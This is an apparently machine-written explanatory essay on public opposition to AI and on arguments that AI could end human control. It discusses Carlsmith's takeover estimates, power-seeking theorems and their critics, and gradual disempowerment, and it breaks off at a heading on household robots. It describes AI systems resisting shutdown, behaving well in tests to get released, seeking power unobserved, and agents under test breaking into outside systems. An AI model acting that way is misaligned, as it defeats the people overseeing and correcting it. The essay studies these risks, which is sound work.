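# Public opposition to further AI development, and whether fears that robots will end human society are justified

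## What people fear, what they oppose, and what would make the fear justified

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of a machine to do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as reading a contract or finding a way across a cluttered room. Many people want governments to restrain its development, and some of them fear that intelligent machines, which they often picture as robots, will end human society. The opposition and the fear overlap only in part. Someone who worries about jobs may want to restrain AI without ever thinking of extinction, and someone who fears extinction may still want the research to continue for the medicines it could yield. Surveys can measure how many people are afraid, but not whether the machines are dangerous, which depends on what the machines can do, how they behave and who controls them.

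### Robots, agents and the models that steer them

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically with some independence. Older definitions were narrower. The Robot Institute of America, an industry group, defined a robot as a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator" for moving materials and tools, which describes a factory arm well enough. Design Quarterly's *The Robots Are Here!* presents that definition alongside the popular picture of a machine-man with superhuman powers. A robot vacuum cleaner fits neither description, since it doesn't manipulate objects or look human, but it is a robot because it senses a room and works out where to go. Household robots, which do domestic work, range from these vacuums, the simplest common kind, to humanoids that load a dishwasher.

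In *The Artificial Alien*, an essay on robots in science fiction, Klass asked whether a robot would still be a robot inside a featureless box, or whether the word names some intellectual capacity. Engineers treat the body and the intelligence as separate, even when they are sold together. The body consists of motors, joints, cameras and a battery. In a modern humanoid, an AI model usually controls the body. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, whereas older robots followed rules that a programmer wrote out. The model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as to put the plates away, and produces a plan or a stream of movements, which simpler software converts into motor commands. The model may run on a chip in the robot's chest or on a server in another country.

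A manufacturer can therefore replace a robot's model overnight without changing its body. One model can control ten thousand bodies, and a closely related model can answer letters or write code without any body. Whether a household robot is dangerous depends on both parts. The body's strength and speed limit the physical harm the robot can do, while the model and whoever can reach it over the network determine how the robot uses that strength.

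An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps and takes actions through software tools or a robot. A system that compares trains to Lyon, fills in the forms and pays for the ticket is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about the trains is not. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Superintelligence means an AI system, with or without a robot body, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

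### Three outcomes and four demands

"The end of human society" can mean several things, with very different consequences for people. Extinction is the death of all humans. In a permanent loss of control, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their lives. A failure that engineers cannot stop for two weeks is a disaster, but it doesn't belong in this category because societies recover from disasters. Displacement is slower and needs no revolt. Machines gradually take over work and decisions, and people lose their influence even though each handover looks sensible.

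Displacement may lead to loss of control, and loss of control may lead to extinction, but an argument that one will happen does not show that the next will. If machines would depend on human technicians for decades, there is good reason to doubt an early extinction, but this has almost no bearing on displacement.

Opponents of AI also differ in what they want. Some want to regulate it, letting development continue under rules such as compulsory safety tests, licences or liability for harm. Others want to slow it, for instance by limiting the computing power a company may use. A pause would temporarily halt the development of more powerful systems while existing ones stay in use. Its supporters have to say whether it would end on a set date or when a condition is met, such as evidence that safeguards work. A ban has no end date, and a pause is in practice a ban if nobody can meet the condition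 for ending it.

What a ban covers matters as much as how strict it is. Banning either superintelligence research or the sale of humanoid robots, such as those that load dishwashers, would leave the other legal.

### When a fear is justified

A fear is justified if the danger is probable enough, given its size, to warrant the response, on the evidence available at the time. A little notation makes this more exact. Let p be the probability of the disaster if nobody responds, q the probability that remains after the response, L the loss, and C the cost of the response, including the benefits it gives up. The response is worth making when

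(p − q) × L > C.

What counts is how far the response reduces the danger. A ban that one country keeps and its rivals ignore might leave q almost as high as p, and then even a grave danger would not warrant it. A cheap response needs much less to recommend it. The same fear can justify compulsory safety tests and fail to justify a ban. (A person who faces a danger that no response would reduce may still be reasonably afraid. The formula only tells that person which responses are pointless.)

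Before the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, physicists worried that the blast might set fire to the atmosphere. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and that the physicist Edward Teller later said he could dismiss the possibility entirely. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the generations that would never have been born. That risk was enough to justify weeks of calculation. Whether it would have justified calling off the test is a much harder question, and the answer depends on what one thinks the bomb achieved. The physicists were right to worry at first, but had far less reason to worry once they had done the calculations.

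Nobody can do the same calculations for machine intelligence, because no established theory predicts how systems that have not yet been built will behave. People rely on judgement instead. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of "making it through". Both estimates are informed guesses, and both cover more than the risk from machines.

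Guesses of this kind can lead to two mistakes. The first is to focus only on the size of L. If L is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any measure, so whoever imagines the worst catastrophe wins the argument. People can guard against this by asking for a mechanism and evidence that it operates, and by also considering catastrophes that could result from forgoing a technology, since people can die for lack of it. The second mistake is to wait for proof. If an outcome is irreversible, conclusive evidence may arrive too late to be useful, which is why Joy wanted an early decision.

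Many people fear robots, and most of them have seen far more robots in films than in life. Neither fact is strong evidence about whether the fear is justified, because people can share a baseless fear and films can happen to be right. Joy met an extreme example of this when he read a passage on human dependence on machines in a book by Kurzweil. He found it persuasive, then turned the page and learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but that this was not enough to dismiss his argument, and he was right to judge the two separately.

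### From Butler to Joy

The fear that machines will take control from people is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young man in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch that applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that the watch had descended from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century, and that human use did for machines what natural selection does for animals, only much faster. Eventually, he predicted, man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. People would therefore survive but lose control, and he thought this had already begun, because a growing number of men spent their lives tending machines.

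Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine of every sort. His tone is half joking, and one step in his argument is a trick, because it treats any objection as confirmation and so leaves no way to find out whether the argument is false. If readers objected that nobody could destroy all the machines, Butler answered that this proved people were servants of the machines.

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play. In the 1923 English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the Robots are artificial workers made of a synthetic living substance. An engineer has designed them without whatever makes a man expensive, since the factory manager thinks the best worker is the cheapest. A town council buys some to sweep the streets. Ten years later, governments are ordering Robots for their armies, Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and people have stopped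 having children. To please the manager's wife, a scientist has secretly made a few hundred Robots more human. The ringleaders of a revolt come from this group, and the Robots issue a leaflet ordering all Robots to kill all mankind, spare the factories and go back to work.

One conversation in Čapek's play covers much of the present range of opinion. The universities petition for limits on production, the shareholders refuse, the governments want more Robots, and nobody dares to demand that the factory stop, because the public finds Robots too convenient. According to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Čapek complained that critics dwelt on the Robots when he was "much more interested in men". The play offers a sequence to examine, from cheap labour to armies to revolt, but Čapek was not making a forecast, and the play is not evidence of how likely any step is.

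Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer, grew bored with this plot, which he called a "dull hundred-times-told tale" in a recollection that Roger Clarke reproduces on his website. He named the attitude behind it the Frankenstein complex, meaning "the unreasoning human fear of robots", and from 1939 he wrote stories against it. An essay on technophobia from Aberystwyth University describes his reasoning that people would design robots with safety in mind, just as they put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. In his fiction, the safeguard was the Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared explicitly in 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, by inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

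The comparison with knives works well as an answer to superstition, but it does not answer an engineer who doubts that anyone knows how to build a robot's equivalent of the hilt. Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, and had concluded that people tend to overestimate their design abilities. It is also uncertain how common the Frankenstein complex is. Robohub's *The original I, Robot had a Frankenstein complex* describes endless debate over whether people really have it, although robotics researchers have devised a formal measure. The measure assesses people, so a high score would not show whether a robot is dangerous.

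Scientists took up the idea in the 1950s. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they had begun to think. He said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had reworked his letter.

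In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" would lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Six years later, in a definition Gizmodo reprints, he described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument assumes that each improvement makes another one possible at a useful pace, which the definition alone does not guarantee.

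Good, who described the intelligence explosion, called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But he also thought that not building it was dangerous, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, brought these strands together in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. The Kaczynski passage that troubled him describes two possible futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, humans keep control of the machines, but that control belongs to a tiny elite that no longer needs everyone else's labour. Machines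 don't take control in this second future, though the difference might not matter to most people. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Humans would be displaced and die out without any hostility from the robots. Moravec acknowledged that governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

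Joy thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were especially dangerous because their products could copy themselves, so that one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research altogether. He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents, but admitted that verification would be far harder for technologies with so large a commercial market. His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought it quite likely that a breakthrough within twenty years would lead to molecular "assemblers", machines that build objects molecule by molecule, but nobody has built a general-purpose one. He also thought that computing power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, which looks less far-fetched now than it did then.

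For years after Joy's essay, mostly novelists, philosophers and a few researchers discussed the subject. It became a mainstream political issue in 2026, after AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations' computer systems and the heads of some leading AI companies called for slower development. Legislators who had been debating rules for AI now also had to take a position on slowing or stopping AI development.

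## The argument that further development will end human control

People who want to stop AI development because they fear losing control of it have two dangers in mind: a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people without anyone intending it, and gradual displacement. These need separate arguments, because if engineers could guarantee that every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, nobody would have to worry about a takeover, but displacement could go ahead much as before.

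### Six steps to a takeover

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divides the takeover argument into six premises so that critics can say which ones they reject. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, outperform the best humans at some kinds of work that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), and model the world well enough to work out what they could do with power over people. Such a system need not be superintelligent or hate anyone. It "seeks" power only in the sense that it selects plans that would increase its control over things like money, computers and people.

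Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would count, and he thinks a permanent loss of human control that nobody had chosen would too. He estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming all the premises before it were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability, given the premises above | Running product |
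|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
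| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which he rounds to 5 percent. The figures are conditional. The 65 percent chance of a trillion dollars' worth of damage, which sounds alarmist on its own, applies only if dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use.

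Outright sceptics deny that such systems are feasible, and Carlsmith himself put the chance that they would not be feasible by 2070 at 35 percent. His argument that machines could surpass people is partly physical. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and have to fit inside a skull, whereas a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. The brain is therefore probably not the upper limit on intelligence, although this comparison does not show how to build something more intelligent.

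The main doubt about incentives is that companies might get the same work out of collections of narrow systems, none of which plans ahead or understands what it could gain from having power. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously in 2021, but it is a weaker objection now that companies sell AI agents that plan over many steps.

Carlsmith was least confident about alignment, and thought it more likely than not that the premise that it would be difficult was false. Developers test their systems before release, and a company whose product stole from its customers would face lawsuits and regulators and might lose its market. Carlsmith also found it plausible that developers could remove many dangerous tendencies by selecting hard against every instance they saw in training. But they can only select against what they see. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns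 that because gaining power often helps a system finish its task and earn its reward, penalties could favour systems that seek power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely. A system that planned far enough ahead might also behave well in tests because good behaviour would get it released. Carlsmith considered this possible, but said it was a fairly specific behaviour that only some systems would have reason to adopt and that developers would be looking for.

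A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Smaller accidents would probably come first, and people would learn from them, which is the best reason to expect that the damage would never reach that scale. But every developer would have to learn from them. Carlsmith expects that once such systems exist, the less responsible developers will use them despite the risk, and the others will feel pressure to do the same or fall behind.

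He thought people would more likely than not keep or regain control even after damage on that scale. Societies do sometimes give up technologies they could have pursued. Several countries cut back nuclear power after reactor accidents, and people have largely refrained from human cloning. An AI system trying to expand would also face practical obstacles, since it would need computers, money and a way to do physical work, and it could hardly build a semiconductor factory in secret. However, correcting course takes time, and people might have little of it if AI systems were speeding up AI research. Safe systems may also cost more or do less than risky ones, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A system with long-term plans could also wait until another crisis had weakened the people monitoring it.

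The last premise is mostly a matter of values. Someone could accept all the earlier premises and still hope that the machines would create something worthwhile. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, but he objects to losing power by accident, before people understand what they are giving up.

### How much weight the 5 percent can bear

Because the probabilities multiply, changing one of them changes the result in the same proportion. Doubling Carlsmith's 40 percent for the difficulty of alignment doubles the total to about 10 percent, and doubling his 40 percent for disempowerment as well brings it to 21 percent. Setting only feasibility and incentives to 100 percent gives 9.9 percent. A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put disempowerment at only 5 percent. Changing just that number in Carlsmith's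 calculation would cut his total to 0.6 percent. The superforecasters' own overall estimate was 1 percent.

When Carlsmith tried similar variations, low estimates throughout gave about 1 percent and high ones about 40 percent. He admits that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he estimated the probability of each premise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3 percent overall, which he would now raise to about 4.

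The number of premises also affects the estimate. People are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the overall probability. Six premises at 90 percent each, for example, yield 53 percent. Carlsmith checked for this effect by compressing his argument into three premises. He assigned them 65, 35 and 20 percent and again got about 5 percent, although he notes that he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

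The opposite complaint is that people need many things to go right to survive, so listing the things that must go wrong makes the danger look too small. If a catastrophe requires six independent failures, each with a probability of 70 percent, the risk is about 12 percent. If survival instead requires six independent successes, each with the same probability, the risk is about 88 percent. The two figures differ only because of how the list was drawn up.

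Carlsmith has also said that he mostly discusses AI risk with friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and that this has probably skewed his judgement in ways he can't fully correct. His figures are best read as a record of one careful person's doubts. They are too unstable to show whether the risk is nearer 1 percent or 20 percent, but either would be large by the standards people apply to other technologies.

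### Why almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

The usual explanation for why a system trained to draft contracts or design proteins would seek power comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any project, and an agent cannot complete any project once someone has switched it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this last point with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee.

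Bostrom paired this with a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. If so, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and act on it. Carlsmith, who also doubts that it would, gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it had learned exactly what people mean by "good".

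Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the intuition a mathematical form. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves among a set of states by choosing actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step that the agent has to wait for it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total, written V\*(s, γ) for an agent that starts in state s. The power of a state measures how well an optimal agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might turn out to have:

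POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E stands for the average. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, so the result measures only the agent's ability to shape the future. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Their central theorem compares two actions, a and b, each leading to states that the agent cannot reach by any other action. If the options available after a include a copy of all those available after b, with the states relabelled, then a tends to be at least as likely as b to be optimal, whatever the discount rate. "Tends to" here refers to a count of probability distributions. Any distribution over a finite number of reward functions can be varied by rearranging the rewards among the states. Among all the versions this produces, at least as many make a more likely than b to be optimal as make b more likely than a.

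A small example shows where the result comes from. An agent can either press a switch that turns it off permanently or go through a door to three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. The four possible final states are "off" and the three rooms. If each has a different reward and only the long-run average reward matters, pressing the switch is optimal only when "off" has the largest reward, as it does in 6 of the 24 possible ways to assign the rewards. In the other 18, an optimal agent avoids the switch.

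In the general case, Turner and colleagues proved only that at least half of the arrangements favour the larger set of options. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the fraction to three quarters for a toy example. They added that in a game like Pac-Man, where a surviving player has many possible futures, dying immediately would be optimal for perhaps one reward function in a million.

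### What the power-seeking results do not show

The theorem is about optimal agents with randomly shuffled rewards, but developers do not choose rewards at random, and no real AI system is optimal. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that even if we ignore these differences, the mathematics falls well short of establishing the conclusion that people draw from it.

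Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, they permanently disempower humanity. A takeover requires the third, but the arguments mostly support the first. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI system with several goals might likewise forgo more power if gaining it would conflict with its other goals.

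Shutdown raises a similar problem. Turner and colleagues show that agents with most reward functions would avoid being turned off, and conjecture that these agents would go on to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Resistance to shutdown matters most when a system is already doing something people want to stop. It explains why they might be unable to stop a takeover, but Thorstad finds little in their theorem to explain why one would begin.

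His most inventive objection uses the theorem against itself by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among them, counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the outside world, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If real agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If they would instead recognise that a thousand ways of counting sheep are worth no more than one, then the number of options is a poor guide to what they will do, and Turner and colleagues relied on that number to conclude that agents would avoid being switched off.

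Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent from facts about rearranged rewards. In the example with three rooms, an agent that values the "off" state most will press the switch, even though 18 other arrangements of its values would have led it through the door. Those arrangements matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead, and the theorem does not establish whether it could.

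In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to analyse agents with randomly selected desires. He found that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their current desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found a tendency to keep options open. Gallow does not think this tendency would lead agents to disempower people, because a world with fewer independent agents might offer fewer options. For example, a machine that subdued humanity could no longer trade or work with people.

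Other philosophers have questioned Bostrom's list of convergent goals, which includes preserving one's present goals. A system with that aim would have a reason to resist retraining. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in Philosophical Studies, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational in choosing means to its goals without protecting those goals from change. If so, engineers might find it easier to correct a system that turned out badly.

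The idea also has defenders. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats it more generally than the theorems, which rely on substantial assumptions about the choices an agent faces. The paper concludes that power is a convergent goal on several definitions, though to different degrees, but it deliberately does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe. A defender of Carlsmith can add that his premises require power-seeking from only some, not most, of the very large number of AI systems that companies and governments might deploy.

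People still disagree about how badly training could go wrong. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but by that standard even a system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned. He asks for evidence of the kind of misalignment that would make a system indifferent to the fate of humanity. Researchers usually give examples of simple systems. One program learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting with plenty of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that systems trained on nearly all of human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes. In a well-known example of Russell's, a superintelligence gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

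That exchange is good evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous instruction, but weaker evidence of what it would do with real power, because a system can describe a moral rule without acting on it. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that nobody has shown the examples he reviews to involve misalignment as severe as the argument requires. Given these criticisms, instrumental convergence is still a reason to watch for power-seeking, but it does not prove that power-seeking will be catastrophic.

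### The claim that everyone would die

Carlsmith treats a takeover as a serious possibility, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expect one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will die, whatever the builder intends.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument by describing AI systems as grown rather than crafted, because of how developers train them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and developers understand the adjusting procedure far better than they understand the resulting numbers.

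They cite evolution as evidence of what can go wrong. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it gave them appetites for sugar and sex rather than a wish to spread their genes, and their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. They argue that training an AI system to be helpful would similarly leave it with preferences that match helpfulness during training but diverge from it once the system has more options. Very few of the futures such a system might prefer would contain living humans. People would die because the system had other uses for the planet's matter and energy, or because they might get in its way.

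Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how an AI would take over. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can predict who will win but not the winning moves. They also think people would have no chance to learn from the decisive failure, because engineers can experiment only on systems too weak to take over, and their methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

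Soares had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the overall risk at more than 77 percent. He thought there was a 95 percent chance that alignment would be difficult, expected advanced systems much sooner than Carlsmith did, and doubted that companies and governments would respond adequately to warnings even if they got them.

The comparison with evolution is the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how AI systems are developed. Evolution also had no way to inspect a brain for unwanted desires and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers control the training procedure and the tests but still cannot read a system's goals from its parameters, and this is largely true. But it is a reason to be uncertain about what those goals will be, and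 that uncertainty does not by itself make a lethal outcome almost inevitable.

Their confidence also depends on how capable the system would be. Carlsmith distinguishes a machine that is better than humans from one that is arbitrarily capable, with a range of possibilities in between. A system somewhat better than the best human strategists would still need time to run experiments and acquire computers, and it would face people equipped with other, obedient AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most capable end of that range. If development gets there suddenly, there may be nobody able to resist, but if it takes years, people may have many chances to detect and correct a failure, provided that earlier failures are visible and somebody acts on them.

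### Losing control without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control even if AI systems do what their owners ask. They focus on the economy, the state and culture, which currently serve human interests reasonably well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to these institutions' dependence on human work and cooperation, which forces them to keep people alive and more or less willing to cooperate. People rarely notice this dependence because it has always existed, and it weakens as machines take over the work.

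In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 percent of national income for over a century. Employers pay workers because they need them, and producers then make what workers want to buy. Suppose an AI system can do a job more cheaply. It works all night, and its owner can copy it for the price of the computing time and avoid the taxes and safety rules that come with human employees. A firm that keeps people in charge will probably lose business to one that doesn't. Even the expectation of automation can start the change, since neither students nor employers want to invest in skills that machines may soon make worthless.

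People might grow richer during this process. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their incomes through investments or state payments while machines make more and more of the economic decisions. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, output booms but machines outbid people for basic resources, much as Moravec expected robot industries to do. People could then struggle to afford food even if entertainment were cheap.

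Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator must avoid alienating the palace guards, who can refuse an order or change sides. A government that collected most of its revenue from automated companies and policed its streets with machines would have much less to fear from its citizens, and so less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore taxpayers. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out the laws.

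A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas spread through human minds, and an ideology that destroys the communities which hold it tends to disappear with them, which roughly limits how harmful a surviving idea can be. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The case did little harm, and although it shows that a pattern can persist through machines, it does not show that harmful patterns will crowd out human culture.

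Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution cannot be relied on to correct a failing one. If voters had the government tax automated companies and pay everyone an income, the problem would move to the state. A government that once needed its citizens' taxes would instead pay their living expenses, gaining economic power over them just as it lost its main reason to respect their wishes. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from automation could spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. Any country that refused to automate would risk falling behind its rivals in wealth and military power.

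None of these steps requires a machine to seek power, so the objections of Thorstad and Gallow do not apply. Aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent the process, since each system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, and that it could end in extinction if people lost the means to secure food and other necessities. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 percent chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Critch's figure is a personal judgement, and *Gradual Disempowerment* contains no calculation to support it.

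### Would people keep their incomes?

For two centuries people have predicted that machines will leave workers with nothing to do, and so far they have been wrong. Machines took over weaving and arithmetic, output grew, and people moved into work that had been too expensive or had not existed. The labour economist David Autor has stressed that automating some tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, answer that earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, whereas AI may eventually compete with them at nearly all cognitive work, including whatever new work appears. The historical record therefore shows what happens under partial automation, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a machine that can learn a new job as fast as a person can.

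A more theoretical objection rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from dividing work even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or mark 1,000 essays in a day, while a person can draft one contract or mark 50 essays. The machine gives up a tenth of a contract for every essay it marks, and the person gives up only a fiftieth, so total output is higher if the person marks essays and the machine drafts contracts.

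The principle guarantees useful work for the person, but not a living wage. A machine can mark 50 essays in one twentieth of a day, and nobody will pay a person more for marking them than that machine time costs. The person can therefore earn at most $100 for the job if a day of machine time costs $2,000, and at most 50 cents if it costs $10. Whether that is enough to live on depends on how scarce machines remain compared with the land and energy that people need. Korinek and Stiglitz consider the possibility that machines multiply so fast that human wages no longer cover basic necessities.

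Bottlenecks might protect wages for longer. If a few essential tasks still require people, those tasks will slow everything else, and employers will pay well for people who can do them. Kulveit and colleagues accept this for a time, but they give a simplified model, based on simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. On that model, rising wages would be poor evidence that people were safe. However, wages collapse in the model because it assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time. If people keep preferring human nurses, priests and footballers, that share may never reach zero.

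Even without wages, people might live well as owners, since the profits of automated companies have to go to someone. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But losing influence over several generations while remaining comfortable is relative disempowerment, which is far from starvation. Property also depends on law, so a machine cannot outbid a human family for land unless a person or a company gives it money to spend, or the law allows it to own things. Governments could refuse to allow AI ownership. Kulveit and colleagues include such restrictions among their proposed remedies, but expect them to work mainly as stopgaps, because those who would give up the most profit have the strongest motive to evade them.

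The comparison with oil states can also be challenged. Norway has had enormous oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, with strong institutions that it had before it found oil. This suggests that citizens can stay powerful even when the government has sources of income other than their taxes. But Norway still depends on its citizens to serve in its army and run its ministries, and no country has yet tested whether democracy can survive without that dependence.

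*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts of AI risk also assume that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs defending, because AI development depends on electricity grids, chip factories, courts and international trade, and a society in serious decline might fail to maintain them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that in their account these systems keep running, perhaps better than before, for purposes that have less and less to do with people. The objection is stronger against accounts in which society collapses first, because a collapse that stopped AI progress, though disastrous, would also interrupt the transfer of power to machines.

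Displacement should be detectable before it becomes irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, AI's share of output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. A sustained fall in the labour share from its historical level near 60 percent would support part of their argument, although ordinary changes in technology or bargaining power could also cause it. A high and stable share would count against the claim that people were losing their economic role, but it would be little evidence of whether people or AI systems were writing the laws.

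## The argument that household and menial robots pose no such danger

It is hard to see how a robot vacuum cleaner, or even a better one, could threaten human society. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, made a similar argument in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay that Robohub reprinted. He complained that the warnings came from prominent people in technology who did not work on AI, and he told his readers to relax.

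### What a Roomba can and cannot detect

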